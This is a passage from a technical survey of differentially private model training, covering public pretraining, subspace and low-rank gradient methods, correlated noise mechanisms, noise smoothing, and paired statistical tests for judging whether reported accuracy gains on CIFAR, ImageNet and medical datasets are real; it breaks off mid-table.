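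In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 from random parameters and from parameters pretrained on synthetic images. Pretraining added 2.7 percentage points of accuracy without noise and 12.5 with the noise that ε = 1 requires. Noise slowed both networks at similar rates during training, so most of the difference came from the starting parameters.

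There is much less evidence about better random initialisation alone. When Bao and Bindschaedler trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds at ε = 1, accuracy ranged from 40.20% to 45.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.81 points. Each seed determines the initial weights, the batches and the noise, so differences in initial weights explain only part of that spread. Keeping the best seed would break the privacy guarantee, which requires truly random noise.

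Setting the last layer's initial weights to zero does have some support. According to the survey in the same paper, Mehta and colleagues improved private fine-tuning this way. The model then starts by giving every class the same probability, so it doesn't use noisy steps to undo random predictions.

### How much of the gap pretraining closes

Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the 500-seed experiment with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. These are the average test accuracies.

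| ε | From scratch, WRN-16-4 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 77.56% | 98.32% |
| 8 | 66.56% | 98.01% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 98.00% |
| 1 | 42.45% | 97.83% |
| 0.5 | Not run | 96.15% |

At ε = 1, privacy reduces accuracy by half a point for the fine-tuned model and by 35 points for the other network. The fine-tuned model's results also vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. But its accuracy falls another 1.68 points between ε = 1 and 0.5, and its error rate at 0.5 is more than twice the rate without privacy. The experiments did not include fine-tuning at ε = 0.1.

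The gain on ImageNet is even larger. Without pretraining on real images, the best accuracy is about 39% at ε = 8. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites 86.8% at ε = 1, which Berrada and colleagues achieved after pretraining on 4 billion web images. That matches the best models trained without privacy on ImageNet alone.

The private training may have contributed little to that figure. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a model that reached 85.7% on ImageNet without fine-tuning on it, which amounts to ε = 0. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on it.

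*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses from privately fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One example is the 6.27-point loss at ε = 8 in the table-to-text example above. That budget is well above 1, so the result does not show how language models would perform at ε = 0.5.

### Choosing the starting data

Tang and colleagues collected results on CIFAR-10 for different kinds of pretraining data. The figures are test accuracies.

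| Starting data | Network | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (De and colleagues) | WRN-16-4 | 56.8% | 79.5% |
| 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, treated as public | WRN-16-4 | 72.10% | Not reported |
| Images from random processes | WRN-16-4 | 72.32% | 85.26% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 95.10% | 95.20% |
| JFT, Google's own image collection | ViT-G/16 | 98.80% | 98.84% |

Both the networks and the data differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of either. Accuracy barely depends on ε in the last two rows because the pretrained models could already distinguish most of the classes.

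#### Small public sets

Some organisations have a few records that they can use freely, for instance from people who gave consent. Ganesh and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues at ε = 2, where pretraining on 4% of CIFAR-10, treated as public, raised accuracy from 64.9% to 72.0%. Using the public images in other ways and averaging the parameters over training added only 2.8 points more in total. Pretraining is therefore the first thing to try with a small public set.

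A generative model can enlarge such a set. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes how Park and colleagues trained a diffusion model (an image generator) on the public images, produced more images like them, and pretrained on the result. This uses no privacy budget, because the generator is never trained on the private data.

When the public set is large but mostly irrelevant, pretraining on a relevant subset can help. The same guide describes a method for private image generators that uses noisy queries to find the public images most similar to the private ones, then pretrains only on those. The queries use some of the privacy budget because they depend on the private data.

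#### Images from random processes

Tang and colleagues avoid real images altogether. Their method, DP-RandP, has three phases.

1. Generate images with an untrained StyleGAN, an image-generating network with random weights. Train a feature extractor on these images to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to different images. This needs no labels and no privacy budget.
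2. Freeze the extractor and train only the last layer on the private data, using a small part of the budget.
3. Train the whole network with the rest of the budget.

The second phase gives the randomly initialised last layer a better start before noise reaches the pretrained layers. Skipping it lowers accuracy from 72.32% to 69.03% at ε = 1, but only from 85.26% to 84.45% at ε = 8. At ε = 1, accuracy changed little as this phase's share of the privacy budget varied from 10% to 40%.

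For ε well below 1, they advise using the whole privacy budget to train only the last layer. This gave 57.10% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 and 40.64% at ε = 0.03. The result at ε = 0.1 is about 25 points above the plain DP-SGD baseline, which scored 32.19% even with the better layer order. However, training only the last layer limits accuracy. Without any noise it reaches 74.05%, compared with 91.69% for training the whole network.

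On ImageNet, the team trained one layer on features from a vision transformer pretrained on random-process images. Accuracy was 26.54% at ε = 1 and 39.39% at ε = 8, the latter slightly above Sander and colleagues' 39.2%. The run used one A100 GPU instead of 32.

Bao and Bindschaedler reran DP-RandP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and got 72.48% accuracy, confirming the published result. When they replaced the random-process images with EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite photographs, they got 70.81%. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the two kinds of pretraining reached 90.65% and 90.58%. An unrelated public dataset can therefore work nearly as well as random-process images, and may be easier to obtain.

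#### Synthetic images mixed into private training

Generated images can also help during private training. A second version of DP-Mix, the augmentation method from the section on training settings, blends each private image with pictures of the same class from a text-to-image diffusion model. As in the first version, each blend contains only one person's image, so the privacy guarantee stays the same.

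Bao and Bindschaedler reran it while fine-tuning a CLIP vision transformer on Caltech 256 (objects), Oxford Pet (cat and dog breeds) and SUN397 (scenes).

| Dataset | ε | Augmentation multiplicity | DP-Mix | DP-Mix with diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 256 | 1 | 80.36% | 81.21% | 89.69% |
| Caltech 256 | 8 | 93.17% | 93.39% | 93.87% |
| Oxford Pet | 1 | 72.21% | 72.45% | 83.24% |
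| Oxford Pet | 8 | 88.23% | 88.70% | 89.41% |
| SUN397 | 1 | 72.65% | 73.19% | 75.12% |
| SUN397 | 8 | 79.54% | 79.57% | 80.57% |

Diffusion images add about 11 points of accuracy over augmentation multiplicity on Oxford Pet at ε = 1, and about one point at ε = 8. The gain from augmentation alone does not grow in this way as the budget shrinks. Pets are everyday subjects that a diffusion model generates well. The method would probably help less with rare diseases, because the generator was trained on few examples of them.

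### Choosing what to train

Training fewer parameters reduces the total noise, so many methods keep most of a pretrained network fixed. The simplest trains only the last layer. Cattan and colleagues trained the first and last layers and reported a gain of 3.2 points over training the whole network. Luo and colleagues trained the last layer, the normalisation layers and the largest 1% of the convolution weights.

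Bao and Bindschaedler compared these choices on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy on four of their six datasets. ISIC 2018 consists of photographs of skin lesions.

| Dataset | Training images per class | Whole network | Random 10% of parameters | First and last layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 2,160 | 95.75% | 96.15% | 93.74% | 94.13% |
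| ISIC 2018 | about 1,300 | 72.34% | 72.41% | 67.78% | 67.76% |
| SUN397 | about 220 | 43.53% | 43.56% | 67.78% | 67.90% |
| Caltech 256 | about 95 | 30.55% | 29.53% | 80.58% | 80.74% |

Training the first layer as well as the last made almost no difference to accuracy on any dataset, compared with training the last layer alone. Compared with training the whole network, it was much more accurate on two datasets and less accurate on the other two. Cattan and colleagues had used residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and their result does not seem to carry over to transformers. Luo and colleagues' method of choosing which weights to train did no better than training a random subset on CIFAR-10, EuroSAT and ISIC.

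Training more of the network helped when each class had over a thousand images, but training only the last layer worked much better when each class had a few hundred or fewer. The similarity between tasks probably matters too, because features learned from ImageNet suit photographs of objects and scenes better than satellite images or skin lesions. The table does not include ε, so the ranking may change at a very small budget.

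Low-rank adapters are a compromise between training only the last layer and training the whole network. They keep each weight matrix fixed and add a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable parameters instead of 589,824. That is 48 times fewer, so the noise vector is about seven times shorter. According to the survey by Bao and Bindschaedler, Yu and colleagues found that adapters can improve private fine-tuning of large models. Another method in the survey trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, which make up about 0.1% of the parameters.

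Fewer parameters are not always better. The survey cites Li and colleagues, who got better results from larger language models with well-tuned settings. This fits the earlier point that the damage from noise depends on how many directions matter to the loss, and pretraining may reduce that number. At ε of 1 or below, training only the last layer is a sensible first choice, followed by adapters or the whole network if each class has thousands of examples. Comparing these options on a similar public dataset uses no privacy budget.

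### Objections to public pretraining

Tramèr and colleagues argue that data on the web is often not public in the sense that matters for privacy, because people post information for a particular purpose, post it by mistake, or don't know that someone else has posted it. In their example, a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chats with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. When a man named Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, the model completes it correctly.

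The company could truthfully reply that its guarantee covers the chats, and that the number came from the pretraining data. That probably wouldn't reassure Peter W. The company is invented, but he is real, and GPT-2 does reproduce his contact details. GPT-2's training data also included a private chat log that someone had published, apparently without the participants' knowledge.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do further harm by spreading information that is already online into new contexts, much as doxing harms someone by gathering scattered details that were already accessible. They also argue that explaining the guarantee more clearly may not solve the problem, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy without having to work out which of their data it covers. They worry that a leak from a "private" model could reduce trust in uses that protect all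 the data, such as the census.

The (ε, δ) guarantee for the fine-tuning data still holds despite this objection, but it is narrower than the phrase "private model" suggests. A fair description would name the pretraining data and state that the guarantee does not cover it.

There are also ways to avoid the problem. Pretraining on random-process images exposes nobody's data, but gives much lower accuracy than pretraining on ImageNet. Developers can also use curated data, ask for consent, or pretrain with DP-SGD, as Google did for VaultGemma, although VaultGemma is years behind non-private models. For images, Bao and Bindschaedler describe a model by Yu and colleagues that learns first from random-process images and then from real ones under differential privacy.

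One objection is that the most accurate private models may be too large to run on users' own devices. The private ImageNet models that Tramèr and colleagues cite have over 250 million parameters. People who want a prediction may then have to send their data to a company's server, which exposes that data even though the model protects its training data. A smaller model without differential privacy could run on a phone, but it might reveal its training data. Encryption methods that would let a server compute on data it cannot read are still far too slow for large models.

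This objection is more serious for some applications than for others. It does not apply if a hospital trains a model and runs it on its own computers. The vision transformer in the 500-seed runs has about 86 million parameters, a third the size of the ImageNet models, and fits on an ordinary laptop. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest training a small model to imitate a large one, and note that interest in powerful small models has grown since they first made the objection.

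Their objection about benchmarks matters most for judging accuracy at small ε. ImageNet contains every class in CIFAR-10, so a model pretrained on ImageNet already recognises cats and aeroplanes before it sees any private data. Fine-tuning mostly adapts it to smaller, blurrier pictures. High accuracy at ε = 1 may therefore reflect progress in public pretraining rather than in private learning. Sensitive data, such as medical records, may look very different from anything on the web. They cite a model that scored 85.7% on ImageNet without fine-tuning but only 59.6% on a medical image task, slightly better than guessing.

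### Tasks far from the pretraining data

In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) tested this on two medical datasets. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, and EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of retinas. The scores are AUC as a percentage, where 50 is equivalent to random guessing and 100 is perfect.

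| Starting data | Trained part | X-rays, ε = 1 | X-rays, ε = 8 | X-rays, no privacy | Retinas, ε = 1 | Retinas, ε = 8 | Retinas, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole residual network | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| None | Small CNN on ScatterNet features | 78.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet | Last layer of residual network | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
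| ImageNet | Whole residual network | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| 2 billion web images | Small network on CLIP features | 80.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

Pretraining still helps, but much less than on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, the best pretrained model beats the best model without outside data by 2.4 points on X-rays and 5.6 on retinas. The larger pretraining set is not always better. Pretraining on web images did best on X-rays at ε = 1, but pretraining on ImageNet did best on retinas. Training the whole network beat training only the last layer on both datasets, which suggests the pretrained features did not suit these images well enough to stay fixed.

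The X-ray results also support part of the account by Ganesh and colleagues. For the whole residual network, ImageNet pretraining adds only 0.3 points without privacy but 3.9 at ε = 8. The gain falls to 1.6 at ε = 1, possibly because the budget is too small to adapt the features adequately.

Mokhtari and colleagues used 20 passes and the same default learning rate at every ε, so the ε = 1 results could probably improve with tuning. Their guarantee protects single images, and CheXpert has about 3.5 images per patient. By group privacy, ε = 1 per image becomes about 3.5 for an average patient.

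Better pretraining and tuning can raise the X-ray scores considerably. Berrada and colleagues reached 86.3 at ε = 1 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, while the best model without privacy reached 93.7. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that public pretraining can help with specialised data, but point out that the study had no baseline trained from scratch. The best score without outside data in the table above, 78.2, is a rough baseline. By that comparison, pretraining may add about eight points, though the networks also differ.

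The retina results are less encouraging. The best private score in the table at ε = 1 is 69.3, while the published record without privacy is 95.1. Part of that gap comes from the weaker model, which reached only 83.6 without privacy. The remaining 14 points are far more than the half point lost to privacy on CIFAR-10.

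## Reducing or reshaping the noise

Pretraining leaves a model with less to learn under noise. Other methods keep the same (ε, δ) guarantee but add noise in fewer directions, make later noise cancel earlier noise, or smooth the noise out after each step.

### What a tenfold cut in dimension buys

The noise vector's length grows with √d, so adding noise in only a tenth of the directions shortens it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, the noise averaged over the run would fall from 1.0 to 0.32 times the longest possible signal. By the Gaussian formula, raising ε to about 0.35 or using 3.2 times as many examples would have the same effect.

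This is the best case because it assumes that the whole gradient lies within the chosen directions. If they capture only a share f of its squared length, projecting the gradient onto them changes its direction. If all examples have the same gradient and clipping still shortens the projected gradient to C, its component along the true gradient has length √f·C. The signal-to-noise ratio then improves by a factor of √(10f).

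| Share of squared gradient captured by a tenth of the directions | Signal along the true gradient | Noise length | Improvement in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 3.2 times |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3.0 times |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.32 | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.32 | None |

A random tenth of the directions captures about a tenth of the squared gradient, so restricting updates to those directions gains nothing. This fits Bao and Bindschaedler's fine-tuning comparison, where training a random 10% of a transformer's parameters changed accuracy by about a percentage point or less.

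Discarding the part of the gradient outside the subspace also introduces a systematic error. Noise partly averages out over many steps, but a direction that never receives an update stays untrained at any ε.

### Finding the directions with public data

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduce gradient embedding perturbation (GEP) in *Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility*, which uses public images to find the directions at each step.

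1. Compute the current model's gradients on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with random labels, and find the k directions that capture most of them. For CIFAR-10, k was between 500 and 2,000.
2. Split each private gradient into the part inside this subspace, which takes only k numbers to describe, and the residual outside it.
3. Clip the two parts separately, sum each over the batch and add noise to both sums.
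4. Add the two noisy parts together to get the update.

Random labels can work because a label often affects the length of a gradient more than its direction. In least-squares regression, for example, the label changes only the length.

The residual still has as many dimensions as the model, but it is short, so it can have a small clipping threshold and little noise. Yu and colleagues clipped whole gradients at 10 and residuals at 2. Releasing two parts raises the noise multiplier by a factor of √2. If the subspace part also has a threshold of 10, the total noise vector for their 20-layer network of about 270,000 parameters is about 3.2 times shorter than in DP-SGD. A tenfold cut in dimension would, at best, shorten the noise by the same factor.

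They also tested a version that discards the residual. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, without pretraining.

| ε | DP-SGD | Subspace only | Subspace and residual (GEP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.6% | 50.3% | 59.7% |
| 5 | 52.2% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| 8 | 56.4% | 63.0% | 74.9% |

Discarding the residual removes most of the noise but gives up 9 to 12 points of accuracy compared with keeping it. On MNIST, the subspace-only version did worse than DP-SGD at every budget, perhaps because the gradients of handwritten digits are hard to estimate from photographs.

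GEP's gains over DP-SGD are large partly because its DP-SGD baseline is weak. At ε = 8, that baseline scored 15 points lower than the plain DP-SGD baseline of Bao and Bindschaedler, which GEP beats by only about three points. This comparison is rough because the networks differ. The smallest budget in these experiments was ε = 2.

Public data may be more useful for pretraining than for projection. In results collected by Tang and colleagues, pretraining on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, treated as public, gave 72.10% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with GEP's 59.7% at ε = 2. Those images came from the same dataset as the private ones, so the result relies on a stronger assumption about public data than GEP does. The two approaches can also be combined. With features from a model pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images, GEP reached 94.8% at ε = 2.

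GEP also needs memory to store k vectors, each as large as the model. In the worked example, with 2.7 million parameters and k = 2,000, they take about 22 gigabytes.

### Low-rank and sparse updates

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization*, do without public data. Their method, reparametrised gradient perturbation (RGP), represents each weight matrix W as LR + (W − LR), where L and R are thin matrices of rank r, typically below 10. The network's output stays the same, but training computes gradients only for L and R and treats the bracket as a constant. DP-SGD clips these small gradients and adds noise to them. A formula then converts them into an update for the whole of W:

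(∂L)R + L(∂R) − LLᵀ(∂L)R

Here ∂L and ∂R are the gradients for L and R. If the columns of L and the rows of R are each orthonormal, this update equals the projection of W's gradient onto the subspace that L and R define. Adapters also train two thin matrices, but they leave W fixed. RGP updates W and chooses a new L and R at every step.

Reparametrized gradient perturbation (RGP) chooses the directions for its low-rank approximation of the gradient from the total change in the weight matrix W since training began. This uses no privacy budget, because the change depends only on values that are already private. The method works if gradients keep pointing in similar directions. Yu and colleagues found that the gradient's main directions from the previous pass over the data captured nearly as much of the current gradient as its own main directions did.

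On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, RGP trained from scratch reached 63.4% accuracy, and DP-SGD reached 55.9%. RGP with random directions reached only 51.0%, so finding the right subspace mattered more than having fewer dimensions. At ε = 2, RGP reached 44.0%, 6.6 points above DP-SGD. Without clipping or noise, RGP reached 91.2%, about two points below ordinary training because of the missing directions.

The gain was larger when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on four text tasks. At ε = 8, average accuracy was 83.9% with RGP and 65.7% with DP-SGD. But Yu and colleagues note that DP-SGD does better with larger batches and full numerical precision, so this gap overstates RGP's benefit. The memory savings are more dependable, because storage for per-example gradients grows with a layer's width instead of its square.

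RGP's image experiments don't go below ε = 2, so they don't test whether past updates still reveal the right directions at smaller budgets, where those updates contain more noise.

Sparse updates, a simpler approach, change only a chosen subset of the parameters and add noise only to those. The choice must not depend on unprotected private data, unlike the choice behind the 23% pruning gain in the diagnostics section. Yu and colleagues argue that the gradients of deep networks are concentrated in a few directions, but that each direction involves many parameters, so a small set of individual weights misses most of the gradient. At ε of 1 or below, the most promising option is to choose the weights using a similar public dataset, as Watson and colleagues did with CIFAR-100.

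### Noise that cancels earlier noise

A model's parameters depend on the running sum of its updates, so the noise in that sum matters more than the noise in any one step. Correlated noise mechanisms therefore subtract part of the earlier noise at later steps. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a simple family of methods that also works for just two steps.

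Suppose a model has one parameter and trains for two steps, with each record appearing in only one of them. DP-SGD releases g₁ + z₁ and g₂ + z₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the clipped gradients and each noise draw z has variance s². The noise in the sum has variance 2s².

A correlated method releases g₁ + z₁ and then g₂ + z₂ − 0.5z₁, where each g is a gradient and each z is noise. The second step subtracts half of z₁, so if z₁ is 2, it contributes only 1 to the sum of the two releases.

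This cancellation weakens privacy. An attacker can add half of the first release to the second and get g₂ + 0.5g₁ + z₂, a second look at the first gradient with fresh noise. To hide a record in the first step, the variance of each draw must rise by a factor of 1 + 0.5², to 1.25s². The noise in the sum then has variance 1.25 × (0.25 + 1)s², or 1.56s², which is still 22% less than with DP-SGD. Cancelling all of z₁ would double the variance of each draw and bring the variance of the sum back to DP-SGD's 2s².

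The benefit of cancelling part of the previous noise draw grows with the number of steps. With 1,000 steps and each record appearing once, cancelling about 97% of the previous draw reduces the variance of the final sum at least 31-fold, but makes single gradients noisier. In a 40-step simulation by Pillutla and colleagues, the typical error in one gradient rose from 1.10 to 1.70, while the error in the running sum fell from 6.02 to 2.34.

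More elaborate versions cancel noise from many earlier steps, using a matrix that sets how much of each past noise draw to subtract. Researchers call them matrix factorisation mechanisms or, when they train a model, DP-FTRL (follow the regularised leader). Google has deployed them for models trained on users' devices, where a server cannot easily sample people at random.

#### Why the benefit shrinks at small ε

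Privacy accountants usually compute the privacy amplification from random sampling separately for each step, then combine the steps. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) identifies this as the main obstacle for correlated noise, which links the steps, and notes that earlier workarounds lost much of the amplification.

Better analyses now exist, but they restrict how training forms its batches. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) describes Poisson subsampling for banded matrices, which link only nearby steps, and balls-in-bins sampling for general matrices. Balls-in-bins sampling puts each record into one randomly chosen batch per pass. It is less random than Poisson subsampling, so it amplifies privacy less.

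Losing amplification increases the required noise by a larger factor at small ε. With 50,000 images, batches of 512 and 20 passes, Poisson subsampling divides the required noise by about 10 at ε = 0.5 but only by about 4 at ε = 8, according to the Gaussian formulas. A correlated-noise method therefore has to cancel more noise at ε = 0.5 to make up for any amplification it gives up.

In *Beyond Square Roots*, Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues (2026) used these settings to compare DP-SGD with several correlated-noise methods, with Poisson subsampling for DP-SGD and balls-in-bins sampling for the others. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch and tuned the learning rate separately for each method and budget. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 95% confidence intervals from three runs.

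| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 12.04 ± 1.04 | 16.31 ± 1.60 | 24.70 ± 2.27 |
| BLT, four buffers | 13.28 ± 2.17 | 17.19 ± 1.25 | 24.78 ± 1.62 |
| γ-BIFR, bandwidth 4 | 12.01 ± 1.02 | 15.98 ± 1.65 | 27.02 ± 1.73 |
| γ-BIFR, bandwidth 64 | 11.61 ± 0.99 | 16.02 ± 1.17 | 30.61 ± 2.35 |
| BISR, bandwidth 64 | 9.16 ± 1.36 | 13.39 ± 1.33 | 29.48 ± 1.94 |

BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz) compresses the noise history into a few vectors, each the size of the model. BISR and γ-BIFR cancel noise from recent steps, going back 63 steps when the bandwidth is 64. BISR cancels in a fixed pattern, while γ-BIFR, which Kalinin and colleagues designed, has a setting γ that controls how strongly it cancels. When γ = 0, γ-BIFR is the same as DP-SGD.

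At ε = 8, both methods with a bandwidth of 64 clearly beat DP-SGD. At ε = 0.5, BISR is clearly worse, and the best method, BLT, is 1.24 points ahead of DP-SGD, but their intervals overlap. The best value of γ for a bandwidth of 64 falls from 0.45 at ε = 8 to 0.30 at ε = 0.5, so less cancellation is better when the budget is small.

Results on the other tasks are similar. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, BLT reached 51.09% and DP-SGD 49.34%, again with overlapping intervals. On IMDb film reviews, with a fine-tuned BERT model, they reached 88.10% and 87.51%. At ε = 1, BLT's half-point lead on IMDb just exceeds the intervals, but Kalinin and colleagues consider the IMDb results inconclusive because they vary too little between methods.

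Another reason to doubt BLT's small lead is that its calculated error is higher than γ-BIFR's. Kalinin and colleagues calculated the error that noise adds to the running sums for a run with 2,048 steps and eight passes, allowing for balls-in-bins sampling. At ε = 1, the error was 29.3 for BLT and 22.4 for γ-BIFR, yet BLT had the higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDb. Either BLT's lead is chance or the error measure is a poor guide to accuracy at small budgets.

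Memory limits the use of correlated noise less than it used to. A bandwidth of 64 requires 63 past noise vectors, which take about 250 gigabytes to store for a model with a billion parameters. A program can instead save the state of its random number generator and recreate the vectors when needed. Earlier work found that recreating 16 vectors adds little time. But DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling is still the sensible default at ε of 1 or below. Correlated noise is more useful when random sampling is impossible or ε is several units or more.

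### Smoothing the noise afterwards

Calculations on values that DP-SGD has already released cause no further privacy loss. The simplest such calculation is to average the parameters from many steps and use the average as the final model, which requires memory for a second copy of the model.

Suppose gradient descent minimizes the loss x²/2 with a learning rate of 0.1 and noise of standard deviation s in each gradient. Once x is near the minimum, the noise keeps it about 0.23s away on a typical step. The average of 100 successive values is only about 0.1s away, because the errors partly cancel.

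Averaging helps less while the model is still moving toward the minimum, because older parameters pull the average back. This is likely at ε = 0.1, where training often ends long before the model has learned the task. Averaging also cannot reduce the noise below its average over the whole run, which in the worked example at ε = 0.1 is already as large as the largest possible signal. De and colleagues included averaging among several changes in their CIFAR-10 recipe, so their results do not show its separate effect.

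Averaging gradients instead of parameters also causes lag, because the old gradients were computed at earlier parameter values. *DiSK* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a simplified Kalman filter, a method from control engineering that predicts how a quantity will change and then adjusts the prediction using a noisy measurement.

1. For each example, compute the gradient at the current parameters and at the previous ones.
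2. Multiply the current gradient by 1/κ, subtract (1 − κ)/κ times the previous one, and clip the result to length C. The setting κ is between 0 and 1.
3. Sum over the batch, add the usual noise and divide by B.
4. Multiply this by κ, add 1 − κ times the last filtered gradient, and use the total for the update.

Suppose κ = 0.1 and the true gradient falls from 1.0 to 0.9. Step 2 gives 10 × 0.9 − 9 × 1.0 = 0. If the last filtered gradient was 1.0, the new one is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which matches the true gradient. A plain running average would give 0.99.

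With κ = 0.1, the noise in each filtered gradient is about 0.23 times as large as in DP-SGD. The filter spreads each noise draw over later steps rather than removing it, since the weights on each draw still add up to 1.

Only step 4 is post-processing, which uses no additional privacy budget. Step 2 uses private data twice, but clipping limits each example's combined contribution to C, so the privacy loss is the same as for DP-SGD. DiSK needs no public data and uses at most twice the computation and memory of DP-SGD.

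The combined gradients can be much longer than ordinary ones, so clipping may remove more of them. The convergence proof avoids this by assuming a large clipping threshold C. With κ = 0.1, C would have to be at least 19 times the longest possible gradient, and the noise grows in proportion to C. Even then, the proven bound is better than DP-SGD's only by a constant factor and has the same dependence on √d/(nε).

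For training from scratch at ε = 8, Zhang and colleagues report that DiSK raised accuracy from 63% to 75% on CIFAR-10 and from 21% to 42% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is much smaller relative to DP-Mix, which had already reached 40.6% at that budget. Zhang and colleagues present DiSK's 36.89% on ImageNet as a new best, but Sander and colleagues had already reached 39.2% at ε = 8.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on four text classification tasks. At ε = 1, DiSK improved on the private version of AdamW, a variant of Adam, by at least 3.8% on every task, compared with at least 1.3% at ε = 6.7. Most methods in this section gain less as the budget shrinks, so this larger gain at the smaller budget is worth checking on a public dataset. Zhang and colleagues did not test budgets below ε = 1.

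## Checking that a reported gain is real and buys the same guarantee

Higher accuracy at the same ε may come from a better method, but it may also come from lucky runs, uncounted tuning, accounting that doesn't match the code, or a weaker privacy guarantee. The checks below cover these possibilities in turn, followed by the question of whether the budget needs to be so small.

### Check that the gain is larger than chance

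Bao and Bindschaedler's study, the source of many of the reruns above, tested 11 image classification methods whose papers claimed the best private results to date. They repeated each method in its original setting, then changed the dataset, network or budget. All 11 gave results consistent with their papers in the original setting, but only seven kept their full gains outside it. The other four were ScaleNorm, automatic clipping, training only the first and last layers, and mixed ghost clipping, a way to clip without storing every per-example gradient. Common weaknesses in the papers whose methods fell short were a narrow set of tasks, results from a single run, and no test of each change on its own.

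The count of seven may be too high. It includes DP-Mix, which Bao himself co-designed, and Luo and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning, whose gain over training the whole network was not statistically significant in the same study (p = 0.67).

A record accuracy can easily mislead. When a vision transformer was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, mixed ghost clipping scored 95.05% and ordinary clipping scored 97.34%. Bao and Bindschaedler set the second figure, a new record for that budget, by accident while running a baseline. They credit the strong pretrained network and some tuning.

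Their runs with 500 random seeds, whose average accuracies appear in earlier sections, also show how much accuracy varies with the seed. The table gives the spread of test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, standard deviation | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 | Not run |
| From scratch, best minus worst | 3.61 | 4.49 | 5.57 | 5.49 | Not run |
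| Fine-tuned, standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned, best minus worst | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

DP-SGD increases the spread both in fine-tuning and in training from scratch. The paper concludes that the spread also grows as ε shrinks, but only the fine-tuning runs show this clearly. When training from scratch, the standard deviation is no larger at ε = 1 than at ε = 8.

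#### A worked test

They recommend a paired t-test, which asks how often a difference this large would appear if the two methods were equally good.

1. Run both methods n times and pair the results. Pairs can share a dataset or a network, which removes variation that affects both methods alike.
2. Take the difference within each pair, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the differences.
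3. Compute t = mean / (standard deviation / √n).
4. Compare t with the threshold for n. With three pairs and the usual 5% significance level, it is 4.30.

At ε = 1, the small network on ScatterNet features beat De and colleagues' method by an average of 4.08 points over three runs. The differences had a standard deviation of about 0.33, which gives t = 4.08 / (0.33/√3) ≈ 21 and p = 0.002. At ε = 4, the lead was only 0.29 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. This gives t = 1.67 and p = 0.24, so the two methods may well be equally accurate there.

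The effect size d, which is the gap between the two means divided by the typical standard deviation of a single method's runs, shows whether three runs were enough to detect a difference. As a rule of thumb, a test needs about 16/d² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The effect size was 9.77 at ε = 1, where three runs are plenty, and 0.86 at ε = 4, where about 22 are needed.

The 0.23-point gain from augmentation multiplicity at ε = 0.1 has an effect size of d ≈ 0.2, so confirming it would take about 390 runs of each method. At the study's measured speeds, those runs would take more than two and a half years on one A100, so the gain can be treated as zero in practice.

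#### Lucky seeds

A t-test offers limited protection against cherry-picked results. Bao and Bindschaedler simulated this by drawing ten of their fine-tuning runs, presenting the best three as a "new method", and comparing them with three random runs of the same method. Without cherry-picking, the test should produce a false discovery about 50 times in 1,000 tries.

| Test | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
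|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means differ by more than the two standard deviations combined | 345 | 357 | 397 | 402 |
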